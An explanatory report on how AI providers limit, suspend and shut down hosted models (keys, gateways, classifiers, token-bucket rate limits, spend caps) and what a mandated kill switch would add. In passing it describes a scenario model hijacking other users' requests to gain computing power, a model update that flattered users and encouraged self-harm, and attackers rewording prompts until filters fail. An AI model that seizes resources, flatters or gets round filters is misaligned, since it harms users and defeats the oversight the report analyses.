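# How AI providers limit, suspend and shut down their services, compared with a government-mandated shutdown capability

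## Who can stop a hosted AI model

A trained AI model such as Claude or GPT-5 consists of a very large set of numbers, called its *weights*, and software that uses them to answer requests. *Inference* means running the model to produce an answer. Most of the strongest models are *hosted*, meaning that a company, the *provider*, keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access over the internet. A *customer* is a person or organisation that holds an account with the provider. Many customers build products with users of their own, who may never learn which model answers them.

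Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's systems, so the provider can refuse any of them. Providers often do, usually for routine reasons such as an unpaid bill or too many requests in a minute. They can also close an account, block a whole class of customers or withdraw a model entirely. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic, the company behind Claude, to shut down a model. A bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July would require large providers to maintain a working way to shut down a model at all times. How much that requirement would add depends on what providers can already do.

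### The path of a request

When a pupil types a chemistry question into a homework app built on a hosted AI model, the question goes first to the app company's own servers. The app company is the AI provider's customer, and it has the first chance to refuse. It can close the pupil's login or filter out certain questions before they reach the provider, and the provider sees neither action.

If the customer's software passes the question on, it attaches an *API key*, a secret string of characters that identifies the account. An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program sends requests to another. Disabling the key blocks requests made with it. Anthropic's *API Keys* lists four states for a key: active, inactive, archived and expired.

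The request then arrives at the provider's gateway, the servers that decide whether to let it through to the model. Most grounds for refusal have their own number in Anthropic's published list of error codes. A revoked or expired key produces error 401, and a billing problem produces 402. Error 403 means that the key is valid but does not cover what was requested. A customer that has sent too many requests in a short time, or has reached its monthly spending cap, gets a 429. Exceeding a spending limit that the customer set itself usually produces a 400. Cloudflare, a network company whose servers sit in front of Anthropic's, rejects ordinary messages larger than 32 megabytes before they reach Anthropic.

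A request that clears the gateway can still fail at the model. Several recent Claude models run with safety classifiers, software that checks whether a request appears to break the provider's rules. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a customer whose request trips a classifier receives a normal response marked as a refusal, with the policy area named. The refusal applies only to that request on that model, and the customer can usually get an answer by sending the same request to another Claude model. Classifiers can also interrupt an answer while it is being sent, a feature that Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* dates to the Claude 4 models.

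The provider can also block an individual pupil. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends, but does not require, that customers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a stable code that represents one end user without revealing personal details. If a user's requests look suspicious, OpenAI may hold back the answer while it runs further checks. If it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks that identifier from the model, and it currently has no way to unblock one. At present it applies these measures to risky activity in biology and chemistry. When a customer's requests repeatedly reach a high-risk threshold, OpenAI sends back errors and a warning email, and if they continue, usually for more than seven days, the whole organisation loses access to GPT-5. Identifiers let OpenAI block one pupil instead of the whole app, which gives the customer a reason to use them. However, a blocked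 pupil may open a new account with the app, and the customer is responsible for preventing that.

Finally, the provider can remove the model from the machines it runs on or disconnect their power. Often another company can too. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) points out that most large-scale AI services run in data centres belonging to cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Depending on its contract and technical access, a cloud company may be able to stop a model entirely, but it cannot switch off a single feature as the developer can.

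### Five kinds of deployment correction

O'Brien and his co-authors, who worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, mainly asked what a developer should do when testing before release has missed a danger, or when a model becomes more dangerous after release because people find new ways to build on it. They called these responses *deployment corrections* and sorted them into five kinds. The classification is theirs, but many of its entries come from an earlier list of safety controls by Shevlane and colleagues. The term later appeared in a U.S. House of Representatives bill, Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which has "graduated deployment-corrections framework" in a section heading.

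| Kind of correction | Forms it can take | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Blocking particular users or groups; serving only an approved list | Access for everyone else, or for the approved few |
| Access frequency limits | Ceilings on prompts, on the model's calls to other software, or on the number of end users or applications | The whole model, at lower volume |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filtering outputs; shortening the text the model can handle at once; ending customers' ability to retrain it | The model without some of its functions |
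| Use-case restrictions | Banning high-stakes applications; offering narrower versions; limiting the tools the model can operate | The permitted uses |
| Shutdown | Pulling the model from the market; cutting the power; destroying it; barring its return until an independent review approves | Nothing, unless another model takes over |

Most of these restrictions have an obvious place on the pupil's path. A block on a user acts at the key or the safety identifier, a frequency limit at the gateway, and an output filter at the model. A ban on a use is harder to place because the gateway cannot detect what the customer intends to do with the answer. Such a ban relies on the contract and on the provider knowing who its customers are. The categories are also imprecise. Limits on tools are listed under use cases but closely resemble capability restrictions. Going back to an earlier version of a model,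 which providers do in practice, has no row of its own; the paper treats it as a fallback for customers who need one.

A graduated set of restrictions is useful even though a shutdown would cover every case. One reason is that different restrictions suit different dangers. Output filters suit a danger such as the design of a pathogen, where one answer may be enough to do harm, while frequency limits suit mass-produced misinformation, where the harm grows with the volume. The more important reason is that a shutdown is so disruptive. It breaks the products of customers who have done nothing wrong, and some of them will move to a competitor. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in certain industries it could lead to deaths or serious economic loss. A company whose only tool is a shutdown will hesitate to use it, so less disruptive tools make the company more likely to act early, as a precaution.

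Companies may be slower to withdraw a model once thousands of other products rely on it. The reasoning seems sound, but the evidence is thin. The paper cites two quick shutdowns: Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay, which had begun to produce toxic messages, within 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that made things up, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it, so these cases cannot settle whether companies will delay when many products do.

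The paper's three invented scenarios show where a graduated response stops working. Sparing some customers makes sense only while the company is confident that the problem cannot reach them. In the first scenario, a company raises its hourly prompt limit, and political operatives use the increase to run automated agents against a small country's government. The company solves the problem by restoring the old limit for everyone except customers in fields such as energy and emergency services. In the second, attackers learn to defeat a model's filters. The company considers a similar exemption but withdraws the model entirely because the attackers could break into the exempted accounts. In the third, a model hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power for a task of its own. An automatic rule cuts off all but a short list of essential customers, who still receive corrupted answers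 because the fault is in the model itself. The team on duty then shuts everything down before dawn, without waiting for the chief executive to wake up.

### Hosted models and downloaded copies

O'Brien and colleagues caution that their corrections work only where the developer, or someone else upstream, controls access to the model. They consider the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for models whose weights are public, such as Meta's Llama 2. Their first recommendation is that developers of the most advanced models keep control of access.

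An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone may download. Someone who runs a downloaded copy sends requests to their own machine or one they rent, without using an account key or passing through a gateway or the developer's systems. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists the controls a developer has over a model it hosts, which are to monitor use, limit the rate of use, detect and investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards and discontinue the model. The developer has none of these controls over a downloaded copy. It can publish safety filters alongside the weights, but anyone with the model can trivially disable them (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

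Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year it released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and people now download that model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. If this model had shown the same faults, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have forced them to.

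Companies can still restrict access to a model whose weights are public. Hugging Face can delete a model from its site, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) considers a significant barrier to casual misuse, though deletion does not affect copies that people already have. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can refuse them service as any other provider can, but those customers can more easily go elsewhere. Cloud companies matter more for open-weight models than for closed ones. Large models need a lot of hardware, most of it in commercial data centres, so a cloud company may be able to find out who is running a harmful copy and turn it off. O'Brien and colleagues liken this to shutting down the servers behind an illegal website, but concede that tracing an incident to the right data centre needs more technical work. The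 method also would not work on a copy running on hardware that its user owns.

A provider can also lose control of a hosted model if someone steals the weights, because the thief could then run the model independently. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. They also estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so for many purposes a person whom a provider refuses can use an open model instead. Open models appeal to many users because running one on their own machine keeps sensitive data there and prevents a company from taking the model away.

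### Four meanings of "kill switch"

When a provider controls access to a model, people often say the provider has, or should have, a "kill switch". They use the phrase for at least four different things: the technical ability to stop a model, meaning a working command that ends inference on every server; the provider's decision to use that ability; a government order to use it; and a legal duty to maintain it, whether or not anyone ever orders its use. In announcing the AI Kill Switch Act, Rep. Lieu's office used the same term for both the developers' technical ability and the government's authority to shut systems down, though the bill covers them in separate subsections.

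A government order will not help a provider that cannot stop its model, because that provider needs engineers. If the provider can stop the model but does not want to, an order may be needed, and a duty to maintain the ability to shut it down would change nothing.

Harrow, a hypothetical company, runs one model for a few hundred clinics. Its engineers write and test a command that halts the model everywhere. Harrow can now shut the model down, though nobody there wants to, no official has asked for the command and no law requires it.

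In June a software update breaks the shutdown command, and no one notices. In July the chief executive learns that the model has been recommending wrong doses and decides to stop it. The engineers run the command, but the model keeps answering, so Harrow cannot carry out the decision.

Suppose the chief executive thinks the doses are fine, but the health ministry disagrees and uses a general emergency power to order Harrow to turn the model off. Even with the order, the shutdown command is still broken, management is still unwilling to use it, and no law ever required Harrow to have one.

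Suppose instead that the doses were right and neither the company nor the ministry wants to stop anything, but a law in force since May requires every provider to keep a working stop command. Harrow has been in breach since June and may never find out unless someone tests the command.

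## Rate limits

A stop command like Harrow's is for emergencies. Providers control everyday use with *rate limits*, which cap a customer's usage over a short period, usually a minute. They count both requests and *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A customer that exceeds a limit keeps its account and its access to the model, and can usually try again soon.

### The token bucket

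According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company limits use of Claude with the token bucket algorithm, which lets a sender save up a little unused allowance. Requiring a full second between requests would also hold a customer to 60 requests a minute, but it is stricter than necessary. A request that arrived half a second late would force the next one to wait too, although the customer's average had not risen. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university textbook on computer networks, uses a case like this to introduce the algorithm.

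We call the tokens in "token bucket" credits, because they have nothing to do with text. The provider keeps a count of each customer's credits, and this count is the bucket. The provider sets a capacity B, which is the most credits a customer can hold, and a refill rate r, which is the number of credits it adds per second.

1. The customer starts with a full bucket of B credits.
2. The provider adds credits at the rate r. When the count reaches B, it stops adding them.
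3. When a request arrives and the customer has at least one credit, the provider takes one and passes the request to the model.
4. If the customer has no credit, the provider refuses the request and leaves the count alone.

To limit tokens of text instead of requests, the provider charges each request as many credits as it has tokens.

Suppose B is 10 and r is one credit a second, or 60 a minute. A customer sends a burst of 12 requests, then a few more, then nothing until half a minute has passed.

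| Time | Requests sent | Credits before | Accepted | Refused | Credits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 12 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 seconds | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 seconds | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 30 seconds | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The customer would have gained 26 credits in the 26 idle seconds before the last burst, but could hold only 10. The capacity prevents a customer from saving up credits over an idle month and using them all at once.

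The bucket also sets a firm upper bound on accepted requests. The customer starts with at most B credits, and the provider adds at most r·t more over the next t seconds. Each accepted request uses one credit and the count cannot fall below zero, so the provider can accept at most B + r·t requests in that time. After 30 seconds, the bound in the example is 10 + 30 = 40. The customer made only 24 requests because the other 16 credits were discarded while the bucket was full.

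The same reasoning works from any starting moment, since the customer never holds more than B credits. *T-Spec Examples for Audio-Video Bridging* (Aboul-Magd) gives the bound for network traffic as b + rT for any interval of length T. A customer reaches it by starting with a full bucket and using every new credit as it arrives. A limit of "60 a minute" with a capacity of 10 therefore lets through up to 70 requests in the first minute and 3,610 in the first hour, so the saved-up burst makes little difference over longer periods.

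Anthropic does not publish the capacity of its buckets. It says a customer's allowance refills continuously "up to your maximum limit", which suggests that a bucket can hold a full minute's allowance. But it also warns that it might enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, which would leave almost no room for a burst.

A *fixed window* is simpler than a token bucket. The provider counts requests from the start of each minute, refuses any after the 60th, and resets the count when the next minute begins. Its weakness is that a customer can send 60 requests in the last second of one minute and 60 in the first second of the next, getting 120 through in two seconds. A token bucket that refills at one credit a second would need a capacity of 118 to allow that.

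Google's daily request quota for the Gemini models uses a fixed window that resets at midnight Pacific time. A customer could therefore use one day's quota just before midnight and the next day's just after, as far as the per-minute limits allow. Google also limits some customers' spending over a rolling window of the previous ten minutes, which has no reset to exploit.

### Counting requests and tokens

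A limit on requests alone would treat a one-line request the same as a 200,000-token document, which takes far more computing. Anthropic therefore sets separate limits for each model on requests, input tokens (the text the customer sends) and output tokens (the text the model writes). A customer that exceeds any of these limits gets an error. OpenAI gives the example of a customer limited to 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute. If the customer sends 20 requests containing 100 tokens, it has to wait, even though it has used almost none of its token allowance.

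The providers count tokens differently. Anthropic estimates the input when a request arrives, corrects the estimate during the request, and counts output as the model produces it. OpenAI counts whichever is larger, the maximum answer length the customer allows or an estimate based on the length of the request. A customer that sets a maximum of 10,000 tokens and gets a 200-token answer uses 10,000 tokens of its limit at OpenAI but only 200 of its output limit at Anthropic. Google's standard per-minute token limit covers input only.

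Anthropic also does not count most repeated input towards its limits. A customer that asks many questions about one long document can have Anthropic keep the document in a *cache*, a temporary store, so that the model need not process it from scratch each time. The document counts towards the limit only when Anthropic first stores it. In Anthropic's example, a 50-token question about a cached document of 200,000 tokens uses 50 tokens of the allowance. If 80 percent of a customer's input comes from the cache, a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute allows 10 million in total. The published input limits can therefore greatly understate how much text a customer can send to a model, though the exemption does not cover output.

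Limits also depend on the model and on the customer's *tier*, the level the provider assigns to an account. Anthropic's standard tiers are Start, Build and Scale. OpenAI's are Build, Launch and Grow, so "Build" is Anthropic's middle tier but OpenAI's lowest paid tier. The table gives the per-minute limits in late 2026 for two Claude models and GPT-6 Astra. The GPT-6 Astra figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

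| Model | Tier | Requests | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Start | 4,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| | Build | 10,000 | 1,500,000 | 300,000 |
| | Scale | 13,000 | 4,000,000 | 800,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Start | 4,000 | 2,000,000 | 400,000 |
| | Build | 10,000 | 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| | Scale | 13,000 | 10,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Build | 5,000 | 1,000,000 (single token limit) | |
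| | Launch | 10,000 | 4,000,000 (single token limit) | |
| | Grow | 15,000 | 40,000,000 (single token limit) | |

Google no longer lists comparable figures for Gemini in its public guide. Instead, customers see their own limits when they log in. Google does say that experimental and preview models have tighter limits.

A customer that does not need the best model or an immediate answer can use Anthropic's services much more than any single model's limit allows. Most models have their own limits, so a Start customer running every model in Anthropic's table at full speed could make 25,000 requests and receive 3.4 million output tokens a minute, 34 times the output limit for Fable 5.2 alone. Anthropic also accepts large batches of requests to process later, under separate limits. A Start customer may have 200,000 batch requests in the queue at once, 50 times the number it may send directly to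 Fable 5.2 in a minute.

All three companies apply their limits to an organisation or a project, so a customer can't get a higher limit by creating extra API keys. The homework app's pupils all share one allowance, which a single pupil running a script could use up. The providers leave it to customers to limit individual users. OpenAI advises customers to set daily, weekly or monthly limits for each user, and to block or manually review anyone who exceeds them. Google's *Rate limits and quotas* describes a tool that lets app developers set limits per user.

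### What happens to a refused request

AI providers generally refuse requests that exceed a limit and return error 429. Operators of other computer networks may instead delay the excess traffic, or mark it as low priority and send it on. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defined error 429 for the whole web but left each website to decide how to identify a user and what to count. It also allowed the response to include a "Retry-After" header, which states how long to wait.

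When Anthropic includes the `retry-after` header, it gives the number of seconds to wait, and any earlier retry fails. The 429 error for reaching a monthly spending cap never includes the header, because waiting a few seconds would not help.

Customers' software usually retries refused requests automatically. If thousands of programs retried at the same moment, they would cause a new surge, so OpenAI recommends adding a small random delay to the stated wait, and making each pause longer than the last when no wait is stated. OpenAI also counts failed requests towards the per-minute limit, which a simple token bucket does not do, so a program that keeps resending a refused request uses up the allowance it is waiting for.

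A customer can get a 429 error without reaching any of its limits if its use rises too fast. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a customer already sending a million input tokens a minute should increase its traffic by no more than 50 percent every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from 1 million tokens a minute to the Grow tier's 40 million takes ten increases, or about two and a half hours. Anthropic has a similar "acceleration limit" but publishes no figure for it.

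### New customers and higher tiers

Anthropic places some organisations with little or no history in an Evaluation tier, with limits below the standard Start limits. These limits rise automatically as the organisation uses the service. Anthropic describes them as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. It does not spell out the reasoning, which is probably that a new account may belong to someone paying with a stolen card, and its owner loses little if the provider closes it. The provider also has no record of the account's normal use to help it spot unusual activity. It is hard to judge how much protection the Evaluation tier gives because Anthropic publishes neither its limits nor how long a customer stays in it.

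The companies differ on how a customer gets higher limits. OpenAI upgrades an organisation automatically once its total credit purchases reach a threshold. Google requires $100 in payments and three days since the first payment for Tier 2, and $1,000 and 30 days for Tier 3. It may still refuse an upgrade after a review, though it says this is rare. Anthropic assigns tiers based on a customer's history and standing. A deposit or purchase does not raise the tier, according to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, but a customer that uses at least half of its current limits can ask for more.

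Someone planning misuse can meet OpenAI's thresholds by spending money, but must also wait to meet Google's. The wait is probably the better safeguard. A well-funded attacker can easily pay $1,000, but a 30-day wait gives Google time to see what the account does and gives the owner of a stolen card time to report it. Anthropic's system could be stricter or looser than either, depending on what Anthropic accepts as good history.

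### Capacity, spending and misuse

Providers give several reasons for rate limits, and a single limit has to serve all of them. The first reason is that computing capacity is finite. OpenAI says that an organisation making too many requests could slow the service for everyone else. Token buckets share capacity only roughly, though. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* contrasts them with *fair queuing*, in which the operator divides an idle sender's share among the others. Under a token bucket, that share goes unused unless the operator has promised more in total than it can deliver. AI providers do not guarantee their published rates. Anthropic describes its limits as maximums, not guaranteed minimums, and Google warns that actual capacity may vary.

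Rate limits can also curb accidental overspending, for example when a programming error makes a customer's software send the same request repeatedly. Per-minute limits are too high to help much with this. GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million output tokens, so a customer on OpenAI's lowest paid tier who used the entire limit of a million tokens a minute for output would spend $3,000 an hour. Google limits spending more directly, to $10 in any ten-minute period on Tier 1, or $60 an hour. Providers rely on monthly spending caps to limit larger losses.

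The last reason is misuse, which covers two different problems. The first is overloading the service. OpenAI says rate limits protect against "abuse or misuse", and its example is an attacker who floods the service with requests. A limit on requests is the right tool for this, whatever the answers contain. The second problem is people using the answers to do harm, such as fraud. Rate limits work less well here, because a fraudster may send no more requests than an honest business does. OpenAI has this second problem in mind when it tells customers to limit individual users to guard against "automated and high-volume misuse".

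Providers' published rate limits look more like capacity planning than a way to prevent harmful use. Limits meant mainly to prevent harm would depend on how much harm a customer could do before someone intervened. OpenAI's customers qualify for the Grow tier by buying more credits, which is weak evidence of good intentions, and they get 40 times as many tokens as customers on Build. Anthropic's Start tier allows a quarter as many tokens on Fable 5.2 as on Opus 5.5, which might reflect caution about a stronger model or a shortage of machines to run it, but Anthropic does not give the reason.

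### How much harm a customer can do before the provider acts

A rate limit restricts a harmful customer from the first request, whatever the provider's reason for setting it. It works before anyone knows that something is wrong, whereas a classifier can block a request only if it detects the danger.

Let d be the time from a customer's first harmful request until the provider stops that customer. The customer can make at most B + r·d requests in that time, by the earlier bound with t = d.

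A fraudster on Anthropic's Start tier might use Fable 5.2 to write phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords or money. If each email takes 200 output tokens and the model never refuses, the limit of 100,000 output tokens a minute allows 500 emails a minute, well below the request limit of 4,000. The calculation uses a full minute's allowance for B, the largest burst that Anthropic's description suggests. The last column repeats the calculation for the Scale tier.

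| Time until the provider stops it (d) | Output tokens, Start | Emails, Start | Emails, Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 200,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| One hour | 6,100,000 | 30,500 | 244,000 |
| One day | 144,100,000 | 720,500 | 5,764,000 |

The burst doubles the total for the first minute but adds less than 0.1% to the total for a day. The bucket's capacity therefore matters only if the provider reacts within minutes. For any longer delay, the total is approximately r·d.

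A real fraudster would probably fall short of these upper bounds. The model would refuse some requests, and someone trying to avoid attention would not run at full speed. The Start tier's monthly spending cap of $500 would also end the campaign within the day unless output cost less than about $3.50 per million tokens. But the table covers only one model and one account, and a fraudster with ten accounts would have ten times the allowance.

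By the same formula, a provider that will tolerate at most H harmful answers has to keep its limit, r, below (H − B)/d. Suppose the provider wants to stop the fraudster before the 10,000th email but needs a day to notice and act. Ignoring the burst, the limit would have to be about seven emails, or 1,400 output tokens, a minute. That is roughly one-seventieth of the present Start limit, and few businesses could build a product on it. If the provider could act within an hour, it could allow about 33,000 tokens a minute, a third of the present limit.

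Halving the delay d before access is cut off reduces the possible harm about as much as halving the rate limit r, and honest customers do not notice the difference. A provider that has to choose would therefore do better to improve its monitoring than to tighten everyone's limits. The delay includes the time the provider takes to notice the misuse, decide what to do and carry out the decision. At Harrow, the last step failed. A reliable way to cut off access shortens only that step. If a provider takes a day to notice misuse and a minute to act, a faster switch would barely reduce d.

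### Harms that need volume and harms that need one answer

A rate limit on a model slows some kinds of phishing but not others. In a traditional phishing campaign, the fraudster sends the same email to everyone. The limit has no effect because the fraudster needs the model only once, to write the email, and can then send a million copies through an ordinary mail program. A rate limit does slow *spear phishing*, in which each message draws on details of the recipient's life or job. Like mass-produced misinformation, this harm grows with the number of answers, because every target requires at least one new answer, and often more if the model also does the research.

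Limits can also hold back AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a long task by repeatedly calling itself and other software. In O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenario of a company that raises its hourly prompt limit, the old limit had forced such agents to stop several minutes into each hour. The higher limit makes the agents practical without any change to the model, and start-ups sell them to the public. Besides the campaign against a government, a network of agents begins stealing trade secrets about computer chips through hacking and spear phishing. Although the scenario is invented, the mechanism is plausible because an agent may need hundreds of requests for what a person would consider one task.

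A rate limit is close to useless when a single answer is enough to do the damage. Suppose someone wants instructions for making a dangerous pathogen and the answer takes 2,000 tokens. The Start limit for Fable 5.2 allows that much output in 1.2 seconds. Cutting the limit to a hundredth would stretch this to two minutes, a trivial delay for someone who plans to spend months in a laboratory. No adjustment would help, because B must be at least one request for a customer to use the model at all. B + r·d is therefore never less than one, however small r and d are. To prevent the first answer, the provider has to refuse that particular request or customer.

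A provider's filters may block a dangerous question nearly every time, but an attacker can keep rewording it until one version gets through. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the attacker will need about 10,000 attempts on average. That takes two and a half minutes at 4,000 requests a minute, whereas it takes nearly three hours at 60 a minute. The lower limit gives the provider time to notice thousands of suspicious failures from one account. It would not help if the attacker had already worked out the right wording, perhaps by practising on an open-weight model, or had copied it from someone else.

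Rate limits also do little when the model is faulty and customers are using it normally. If Harrow's model recommends wrong doses, and 300 clinics each ask it about 40 patients a day, it gives 12,000 answers a day, any of which could injure someone. Each clinic sends a request every few minutes during working hours, far below any limit in the table. A limit low enough to help would also keep the clinics from using the model for ordinary work.

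## Usage caps

A *usage cap* is a ceiling on total use or spending over a period such as a week or a month. A customer who reaches it loses access until the period ends. A rate limit only slows a customer down, so even a modest one lets through millions of tokens over a day.

### Monthly spend caps

Anthropic caps an organisation's API spending per calendar month at $500 on the Start tier, $1,000 on Build and $200,000 on Scale. Customers on the Custom tier, who negotiate their own terms, have no cap. An organisation that reaches its cap gets an error for every request until midnight UTC on the first day of the next month, unless Anthropic moves it to a higher tier sooner. The cap covers all models together, so a customer can't get around it by switching to another Claude model, as it often can with a rate limit.

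A customer can also set its own lower cap, either for the whole organisation or for a *workspace*, a subdivision of the account. The homework app company could put its pupils' questions in one workspace and its engineers' experiments in another with a cap of $100. If an experiment went wrong and sent the same request all night, the cap would stop it at $100 without interrupting the pupils' service.

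The customer can raise or remove its own cap at any time, but only Anthropic can raise the cap that comes with the tier. A self-imposed cap therefore protects a customer against its own mistakes, and probably against a thief who has copied one of its API keys, but it doesn't restrain a customer who intends harm.

### How soon a customer reaches the cap

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's price as $40 per million output tokens and $8 per million input tokens. A Start customer who uses the full limit of 100,000 output tokens a minute spends $4 a minute on output and reaches the $500 cap after 125 minutes. With the previous version, Fable 5.1, which costs $50 per million output tokens, the customer reaches the cap after 100 minutes. A customer who also sends Fable 5.2 the maximum of 500,000 input tokens a minute spends another $4 a minute and reaches the cap in just over an hour.

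A customer with a cap of C dollars, a price of p dollars per token and a rate limit of r tokens a minute can reach the cap after C/(p·r) minutes. Only the rate limit restricts use until the customer reaches the cap, which then stops all use. The most output the customer can get in t minutes is the smaller of B + r·t, the bound from the token bucket, and C/p, the number of tokens that C dollars will buy. The table applies this to Fable 5.2, counting output only and ignoring the initial burst.

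| Tier | Monthly cap | Output limit per minute | Time to reach the cap at full speed | Tokens the cap buys | Average per minute if spread over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 100,000 | 2 hours 5 minutes | 12.5 million | 289 |
| Build | $1,000 | 300,000 | 1 hour 23 minutes | 25 million | 579 |
| Scale | $200,000 | 800,000 | 4 days 8 hours | 5 billion | 115,741 |

The cap limits a Start customer with steady traffic to an average of 289 tokens a minute, about 1/350 of what the rate limit allows, so the rate limit matters only in bursts. A Build customer can reach the cap sooner than a Start customer, because Build's rate limit is three times as high but its cap is only twice as high.

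A fraudster writing phishing emails of 200 tokens each could generate 720,500 a day if only the Start tier's rate limit applied. The usage cap cuts that to 62,500. On the Scale tier, the cap makes no difference for the first four days and would eventually allow 25 million emails. If Anthropic takes a day to notice a fraudster, the cap limits the harm substantially on Start but hardly at all on Scale.

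The cap is looser than it looks for two reasons. Anthropic sets it in dollars, so customers can use more tokens when prices fall. When the price of output fell from $50 to $40 per million tokens, a Start customer's maximum rose from 10 million to 12.5 million tokens a month under the same $500 cap. The cap also resets each calendar month, so a fraudster who started 125 minutes before the reset could use up two months' caps, $1,000 in all, in a little over four hours.

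### Subscription allowances

People who pay a flat monthly fee for the Claude or ChatGPT apps have allowances instead of spend caps. According to Anthropic, most of Claude's paid plans have a five-hour allowance and a weekly one. The five-hour allowance starts with the user's first message and resets in full five hours later. The weekly allowance resets at a fixed time that Anthropic assigns to the account. Verified accounts on Ultra, a more expensive plan, have only the weekly allowance.

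OpenAI has similar five-hour and weekly limits for Work and Codex, the parts of ChatGPT that carry out longer office and programming tasks. Harder tasks use more of the allowance, so OpenAI gives estimates rather than a fixed number of messages. For the Plus plan, it estimates 5 to 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra in five hours, or 350 to 3,000 to the smaller GPT-6 Luna. Its Pro plans currently have no five-hour limit.

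The companies say they set these allowances mainly because computing is expensive and scarce. OpenAI dropped the five-hour limit in July 2026 and brought it back for Plus subscribers on 25 August. In a post quoted by tbreak, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex and ChatGPT at OpenAI, said the limit would "smoothen the load on our compute". He also said that newer users had been using up their weekly allowance by accident, and Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026) adds that this had left them confused. A five-hour allowance therefore works partly as a slow rate limit that spreads a user's weekly allowance over the week.

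Anthropic added its weekly limits in August 2025, when some subscribers were running Claude Code, its programming tool, day and night. In the announcement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Anthropic mentioned one user on a $200 plan whose use of the models had cost tens of thousands of dollars. It expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. It also complained of people sharing accounts and reselling access, VentureBeat reported, and developers objected that the limits would penalize everyone for what a few had done. In May 2026 Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on most paid plans, and its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* attributed the increase to new computing capacity. This suggests that the limits were not there mainly to prevent harm.

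### Budgets for agents

Caps matter more for agents, because an agent can spend money unsupervised for hours. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can work on an engineering problem for days and direct more than a thousand *subagents*, each doing part of the job. They all draw on the same account. If a Start customer spread $500 evenly over a three-day job, the job could use about 2,900 output tokens a minute, or 29 a minute for each of a hundred subagents working at once.

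A customer can give an agent a budget by running it in its own workspace and capping that workspace's spending. Anthropic's *Set Spend Limit* describes how the customer's software can set these caps automatically, a feature still in preview. Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can cap each employee's spending on usage credits, and an employee without a personal limit inherits one from a group, a type of seat or the whole organisation.

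Subscribers' agents are limited by five-hour and weekly allowances. Citing Anthropic's documentation, ccclub's *Claude Code limits, explained* (2026) points out that one large job split among many subagents can use up the week's allowance before the five-hour period ends, so waiting for the next five-hour period doesn't help. OpenAI warns that a task counts against the allowance even if the agent makes a mistake or never finishes.

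Unlike most safety controls, a spending cap works without anyone having to detect a problem. An agent that is stuck in a loop, or doing something its owner never wanted, stops when the money runs out. It may stop at a bad moment, though, such as halfway through moving a company's records to a new database. The cap also blocks only new requests to the model, so a program the agent has already started on the customer's machine will keep running.

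Recent versions of Claude Code can resume an interrupted task shortly after the allowance resets. This is convenient when the agent was doing good work, but an agent that was deleting the wrong files would also resume.

### Bing Chat and Character.AI

In February 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine with no limit on conversation length. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* explains that in long sessions the model sometimes confused its own answers with search results and with what the user had written. People began to report odd and disturbing replies.

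Later that month Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, with each turn consisting of one question and one reply. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could confuse the model. It added that most people found their answer within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Users who reached the session limit had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation from the model's context.

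Microsoft raised the limits soon after users complained. Within about a week it allowed 6 turns per session and 60 per day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. It raised the daily limit to 100 on 24 February, then allowed 10 turns per session and 120 per day on 8 March. An executive cited engineers' progress on quality in a post reproduced by Digital Trends (2023). By the end of March, users reported limits of 20 turns per session and 200 per day.

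The model went wrong as conversations grew longer, so the session limit addressed the cause and gave the engineers time to work on it. The daily limit did less, because the model would have started each conversation afresh even if a user had ten short ones in a day. Microsoft's announcement does not include a count of the disturbing replies, so it is hard to tell how much the cap reduced them.

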